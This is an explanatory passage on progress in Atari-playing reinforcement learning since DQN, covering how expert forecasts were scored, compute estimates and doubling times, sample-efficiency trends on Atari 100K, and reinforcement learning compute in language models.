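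The doubling time depends less on which DQN score is used than on whether the starting and final scores come from the same kind of test. Scores from human starts (68% for DQN, 358% for Ape-X) also give a doubling time of 14 months. It falls to 11 months if the starting score is the 48% in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, which covers fewer games, and the final score is 434%.

### Did Agent57 settle the survey question?

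In April 2020, Grace considered four possible objections. The first was that the program might not have outperformed professional testers. It had done so in at least 49 of the games, because their baseline came from DeepMind's tester, and she assumed that the baseline for the other eight met a similar standard. The tester may not have been a strong player, but the survey had asked about testers, not champions.

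She also thought that Agent57 used no game-specific knowledge in any likely sense of the phrase, though she said she did not know the technical details well.

The word "all" was a harder problem, because there are hundreds of Atari 2600 games. Bellemare and colleagues had drawn 50 of the benchmark games at random from 123 that met their conditions, such as having a single-player mode. Grace therefore saw no reason to think that the chosen games were unusually easy. The random draw is good evidence, because if six of the 123 games had been too hard for a program like Agent57, a sample of 50 would have missed all six only about 4% of the time. But the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because researchers had spent eight years developing methods on these particular games. Grace considered this too, and doubted that a well-resourced lab would need more than a year to close any gap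 on other games.

Finally, she checked for other problems with the result. She knew of none, but suggested waiting a few weeks. She concluded that the task was "more likely than not" already feasible, about six years before the date by which the median respondent had given it a 50% chance.

If she was right, the respondents were too cautious on this question, though it is hard to say by how much. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and the survey had 32 tasks, so a well-calibrated group should expect an early success among them.

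### Scoring the whole survey

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) graded all 32 tasks as of February 2023. He treated each median answer as a single forecast, usually rounding down to the nearest probability for which respondents had given a date. For instance, a task given a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10%. He judged that 10 tasks had become feasible, while the experts had expected about 9.

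Levermore's corrected post gives the experts a Brier score of 0.21, while an earlier version gives 0.19. The difference comes from one task, explaining a program's moves in a computer game, which he first counted as not achieved and later as achieved. He also rescored the forecasts as if the experts had expected everything 1.2 or 1.5 times sooner or later. Those scores were worse, between 0.24 and 0.29, so he concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate overall.

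Levermore marked the all-Atari task as not achieved, nearly three years after Grace had judged it probably feasible. He counted only what labs had publicly shown, and nobody had shown a program beating testers on every Atari game. Under his method the experts' forecast was 10%, which gets a penalty of 0.01 if the task was out of reach and 0.81 if it was feasible. Changing this one verdict would worsen the score for the whole survey from 0.21 to 0.24, close to the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that Levermore counts as achieved, would also have scored 0.21, although nobody knew that share in 2016.

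Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the survey separately and also marked the Atari task as not achieved. He described the task as beating "the best human Atari players", a much higher bar than the professional testers in the original question. Alexander was impressed by the 2016 answers until he compared them with a repeat survey from 2022. The median date by which respondents gave the Atari task even odds had moved from 2026 to 2027, although Agent57 was by then two years old. Respondents in 2022 also put poker at World Series level five years away, even though he and two other judges agreed that a program had reached it in 2019. He suspected that many respondents were giving whatever number of years sounded reasonable for a hard problem. If so, the 2016 answers may have been accurate partly by luck.

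In a second Atari question, the survey's respondents estimated when a program would beat human novices on half the games after only 20 minutes of play. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2021. Levermore and Alexander both marked this as not achieved by 2023. The respondents were probably too optimistic about how quickly programs would learn the games, though too pessimistic about the final scores.

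Brundage was too optimistic about the hardest games, giving a 70% chance of superhuman play on Montezuma's Revenge by the end of 2017, while the survey respondents were probably too pessimistic, giving only a 10% chance of success on every game by 2021. The most accurate forecasts were of the median score, which barely depends on the few games where a program fails completely. A program could reach a median of 434% while scoring nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. Success on every game depends on the games where programs do worst, and a smooth trend in the median gives little warning of when somebody will find a method that works on those.

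### Was DQN itself a surprise?

All these forecasts were made after DQN, so they cannot show whether people expected its results. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, a DeepMind retrospective from August 2026, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) describe the Nature paper's influence, writing that it "helped catalyze the modern era of deep reinforcement learning". They also write that many experts had thought the 2016 victory of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, over Lee Sedol was still a decade away, but they mention no such expectation for DQN.

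DQN probably surprised many people in the field, judging by the disappointment after TD-Gammon and the common doubts about neural networks in games. This evidence is indirect. Before 2013, nobody seems to have published a probability or a date for a program that could learn dozens of Atari games from the screen, so there is no forecast to compare with DQN's results.

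## Growth in compute and training data measured from DQN, 2018 to 2026

Bellemare had warned that Ape-X outperformed earlier programs partly because it used more resources. Two studies measured how fast such resources grew, one by counting operations and the other by counting frames of play, and both included DQN as an early data point.

### Counting DQN's operations

OpenAI, an American AI company, estimated the training compute of well-known systems in *AI and Compute* (2018). For the 2013 DQN, it counted the multiply-adds in one pass through the network. The first layer applies 16 filters of 8 × 8 pixels at 20 × 20 positions on three input images, which takes 20 × 20 × 16 × 8 × 8 × 3, or 1.23 million. The next two layers take 0.66 million each, for a total of about 2.5 million. The full sum is:

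$$2.5\times10^{6} \times 5\times10^{6} \times 32 \times 2 \times 3 \approx 2.4\times10^{15}$$

The remaining factors are 5 million updates, 32 stored moves per update, two operations per multiply-add, and 3 for training. The last factor is 3 because training involves computing the output and then working out how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much computation. OpenAI gives the result as 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP, or 2.7 × 10^-5 petaflop/s-days.

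OpenAI's figure covers one game, so all seven would take about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP. The network also had four input images rather than three, which adds 16%. Computing the targets adds another third because it takes an extra forward pass for every stored move. Playing the game adds less than 1%, since the program uses one pass to choose an action and the equivalent of 128 to learn from a batch. With these corrections, one game takes 3.8 × 10^15 FLOP, about 1.7 times OpenAI's figure and within the factor of two to three that OpenAI was aiming for.

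The number of updates is less certain. Mnih and colleagues describe one update after every action, so their 10 million frames imply 2.5 million updates if the frame count includes skipped frames, and 10 million if it does not. OpenAI's figure of 5 million is between the two.

The estimate also leaves out discarded runs. Nobody has published how many there were for DQN, but they can account for a large share of total compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) reports this for recent AI developers.

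For other systems, OpenAI estimated compute by multiplying the hardware's top speed by the training time and assuming that a graphics card runs at a third of that speed. Counting operations is the better method for DQN, because a baseline inferred from hardware could be far too high. Mnih and colleagues report that 50,000 updates took about half an hour, so 5 million would take about 50 hours. For a GTX 580, a common card of the time, the hardware method gives 9 × 10^16 FLOP, about 40 times the direct count, probably because DQN's network was too small to keep such a card busy.

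The same count for the 2015 network runs as follows:

| Layer | Calculation | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| 32 filters, 8 × 8 | 20 × 20 × 32 × 8 × 8 × 4 | 3.28 million |
| 64 filters, 4 × 4 | 9 × 9 × 64 × 4 × 4 × 32 | 2.65 million |
| 64 filters, 3 × 3 | 7 × 7 × 64 × 3 × 3 × 64 | 1.81 million |
| 512 units | 7 × 7 × 64 × 512 | 1.61 million |

The output layer adds a negligible amount, so one forward pass takes about 9.35 million multiply-adds. The 2015 program made one update for every four actions, as Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), so it made 12.5 million updates over 50 million actions. OpenAI's formula then gives 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP per game, about ten times its figure for 2013. Including the compute for calculating targets and playing would raise the total to 3.1 × 10^16 FLOP.

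### How the baseline changes the growth rate

OpenAI measured growth from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned Go by playing against itself. Training AlexNet took 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by direct count and 0.0058 by the hardware method. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives about 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI reported a 300,000-fold increase and a doubling time of 3.4 months.

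DQN came out more than a year after AlexNet and used about 1/200 of its compute. In the table, the endpoint stays the same and only the baseline changes. The first row is OpenAI's result. The other rows are new calculations that multiply 300,000 by the ratio of AlexNet's compute to DQN's.

| Baseline | Growth to AlphaGo Zero | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 300,000-fold | 61 | 3.4 months |
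| DQN 2013, one game | 60 million-fold | 46 | 1.8 months |
| DQN 2015, one game | 6 million-fold | 32 | 1.4 months |
| DQN 2015, all 49 games | 130,000-fold | 32 | 1.9 months |

Compute doubles faster when growth to AlphaGo Zero is measured from the 2015 network than from the 2013 one. The 2015 network used ten times as much compute, so there was less growth left to measure, but that growth took fewer months. Errors in the compute estimates affect the doubling time much less than the choice of starting network does. If the estimate for AlexNet were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time would change by only about 0.3 months.

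Carey's figures can be used to check whether a doubling time of 1.8 months is believable as a trend. Carey put AlphaGo Zero's cost at about $10 million and assumed that the US government might spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, on a single experiment. At OpenAI's growth rate, experiments would reach that limit in five to six years. With a doubling every 1.8 months, they would reach it in less than two and a half years, so someone would have had to run a $200 billion experiment by about the end of 2020.

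The calculation is flawed because it compares a small experiment with one of the largest of its time. OpenAI looked for systems that used a lot of compute for their time, and estimated that most results from 2012 to 2014 used between 0.001 and 0.1 petaflop/s-days. The low end of that range is nearly 40 times the compute used for the 2013 DQN.

A larger sample makes the result less sensitive to any single system. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) covers more than 120 systems, compared with about 15 in OpenAI's study. Epoch AI, a research group, found three trends:

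- Before deep learning, training compute doubled about every 20 months.
- From some point between 2010 and 2012, it doubled about every 6 months.
- From 2015 or 2016, a separate group of very large systems appeared, mostly from big companies. They used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as other systems of the same year, and their compute doubled about every 10 months.

The jump to very large systems may explain most of the difference between OpenAI's result and Epoch AI's, because AlexNet came before the jump and AlphaGo Zero came after it. Dividing the 300,000-fold growth by 100 to 1,000 to remove the jump gives a doubling time of five to seven months, close to Epoch AI's six. This assumes that AlphaGo Zero was typical of the very large systems, which is doubtful because it used so much compute.

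Even Epoch AI's headline figure for growth in training compute depends on the choice of endpoints. A 10-billion-fold increase since 2010, if spread evenly over twelve years, would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, which is faster than the fitted trend. Epoch now refers readers to a later estimate that training compute for frontier models grows by a factor of four to five a year, doubling every five to six months.

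### Frames of play and sample efficiency

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, started from the 2015 paper and counted frames. The most ambitious Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, a 450-fold increase that corresponds to a doubling about every seven months. Over the same period, training became much faster:

| Program | Date | Frames per game | Training time | Frames per second, relative to DQN |
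|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 200 million | 9.5 days | 1 |
| Ape-X | March 2018 | 22.8 billion | 5 days | 217 |
| R2D2 | September 2018 | 37.5 billion | 5 days | 356 |
| MuZero | November 2019 | 20 billion | 12 hours | 1,900 |

Ape-X and R2D2, both from DeepMind, collected experience on hundreds of processor cores at once, and MuZero ran on tens of Google's specialized AI chips. DQN's 200 million frames equal 38.6 days of game time, not the 38.6 hours Dorner gives. Dorner's figure of 47.6 years for the 90 billion frames is correct.

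More frames made higher scores possible, so Dorner also measured how quickly programs improved when the amount of play was held fixed. One measure was the best median score, which doubled about every 12 months when programs could use any number of frames and about every 23 months when they were limited to DQN's 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from using more frames, and the rest from better methods and more computation per frame. This fits Bellemare's objection to the Ape-X comparison, though the trend lines are based on few data points.

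The other measure was sample efficiency. Dorner read published learning curves to find how many frames each program needed to match DQN's median score on 57 games, and then fitted an exponential curve to the lowest number achieved so far. Sample efficiency doubled every 11 months by this measure. He repeated the exercise with the scores of three improved versions of DQN:

| Score to match | Doubling time |
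|---|---|
| DQN | 11 months |
| Double DQN | 10 months |
| Dueling DQN | 15 months |
| C51 | 18 months |

Over five years, a doubling every 11 months makes programs 44 times as efficient, while a doubling every 18 months makes them 10 times as efficient. The slower figure is uncertain because the record for matching C51 changed only once in three years. The faster one is also open to doubt, because the published learning curves often stopped short of the scores reported in the same papers, and the shortfall was second largest for DQN. Dorner thinks this may have made the baseline too weak and the progress look too fast.

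DQN's developers also had little reason to limit the number of frames they used, since the emulator took little compute to run. When researchers later retuned Rainbow to learn from little data, mainly by updating the network more often, its sample efficiency rose more than tenfold, though the underlying method stayed the same. Some of the progress since DQN therefore reflects a change in researchers' goals, and similar tuning might have made DQN itself more efficient.

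### Atari with two hours of practice

Researchers still use DQN's budget of 200 million frames per game. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for example, reports five runs of that length on each of ten games. Most work on sample efficiency now uses Atari 100K, a test that gives programs 100,000 actions, or 400,000 frames, on each of 26 games. This is just under two hours of play per game and 1/500 of what DQN had in 2015. It is also close to the practice time of DeepMind's human tester, so it removes the difference in practice that Lake and colleagues had objected to.

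*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a new program with earlier ones. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores, so a few extreme games don't dominate it.

| Program | Interquartile mean | Median | Mean | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER (retuned Rainbow, 2019) | 18% | 19% | 35% | 2 of 26 |
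| DreamerV3 | 49% | 47% | 112% | 9 of 26 |
| BBF (2023) | 105% | 92% | 225% | 12 of 26 |
| Chen and colleagues' program | 107% | 105% | 180% | 14 of 26 |

BBF (short for "Bigger, Better, Faster") and the new program both descend from DQN, while DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains inside it. The new program leads BBF on three of the four measures, but by only two points on the interquartile mean. The table leaves out EfficientZero V2, which Feigenbaum and colleagues name as another strong method, so 107% may not be the record.

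BBF's median of 92% is higher than the 79% that DQN reached in 2015 with 500 times as much play. If we count BBF as matching DQN in mid-2023, sample efficiency doubled about every 11 months, the same as Dorner's figure. The agreement may be a coincidence. DQN's median covers 57 games, including Montezuma's Revenge, while BBF's covers the 26 games of Atari 100K, which don't require advanced exploration or memory, so the comparison may favor BBF. But BBF may also have passed DQN's level before the end of its two hours of play, which would make the true doubling time shorter.

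These programs need less experience because they do more computation on each move. At its best setting, BBF makes eight updates per action, compared with DQN's one update per four actions. It makes 800,000 updates in total, about a sixteenth of DQN's 12.5 million, but each one involves a network with 39 million weights instead of 1.7 million. So the reduction in computation must be far smaller than the 500-fold reduction in play, and there may be none.

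Feigenbaum and colleagues measured this trade-off in November 2026. To save computing time, they ran BBF with two updates per action instead of eight, and its interquartile mean was 84%. Training five BBF networks together and averaging their estimates raised the score to 96% but took about eight times as much computing time. A single network of about the same total size did worse than the original, at 72%, and took 14 times as long. A claim about sample efficiency should therefore also state the compute, because the same program can look more or less efficient depending on how often it updates.

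### Reinforcement learning in language models

Much of the growth in reinforcement learning is now in language models. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good answers to problems and adjusting its weights accordingly. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a shift of effort towards this second stage after OpenAI scaled up pretraining about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. The first models trained this way to reason at length used far less compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

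That share has since grown, though developers publish few totals. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop mainly to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training, where extra compute brought better returns. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, also credit major recent gains to more compute for reinforcement learning. The most specific public comparison concerns Composer 1.5, a model from the coding company Cursor. According to the business blog Digital Applied (2026), Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold and spent more compute on post-training than on pretraining. But one company's ratio doesn't establish a trend, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin.

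Even with better data, it would be unfair to put these figures on one curve with DQN. DQN started from random weights, so its training compute covers everything it learned about a game. A language model has already learned a great deal in pretraining before reinforcement learning begins. Counting only the reinforcement learning compute omits the compute used for that earlier learning, but if pretraining compute is added, the curve no longer measures reinforcement learning. The combined total can reasonably appear in a general history of training compute such as Epoch AI's, where DQN would be one small early system among many.

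The methods of counting compute also differ. For a model with N weights, *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2N operations for each token, or piece of text, that the model generates and 6N for each token it trains on. If the model trains once on all the text it generates, generation takes a quarter of the compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts the compute used to run a reference copy of the model. OpenAI's calculation for DQN left out the compute used to play the games, which is the equivalent of generating text. This omission hardly mattered because DQN trained on each move several times.

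More compute on a curve measured from DQN would not necessarily mean better play. In *AtariBench* (2026), leading models that handle both images and text played 30-second stretches of Atari games. Programs trained for a single game ranked first on 14 of the 16 games where the comparison was possible.

Another program that learns one game from scratch is a closer match for DQN. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained one with 10^19 FLOP and set a record on Craftax, a game that generates new levels each time. That is about 4,300 times OpenAI's estimate for the 2013 DQN and 450 times the 2015 figure for one game. Measured from those two starting points, compute doubled every 13 and 16 months respectively, compared with less than every two months when the endpoint is AlphaGo Zero. The Craftax figures do not describe the largest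 game-playing systems, since AlphaGo Zero used about 16,000 times as much compute nine years earlier.

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind could predict how well larger programs would do in Craftax. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points on a chess-style Elo rating, enough for the larger program to outscore the smaller one on roughly 78% of test levels. The average game score was much harder to predict. They also found that the best network size shrank as compute grew over one range of training budgets, and they doubt that every game has a scaling law.
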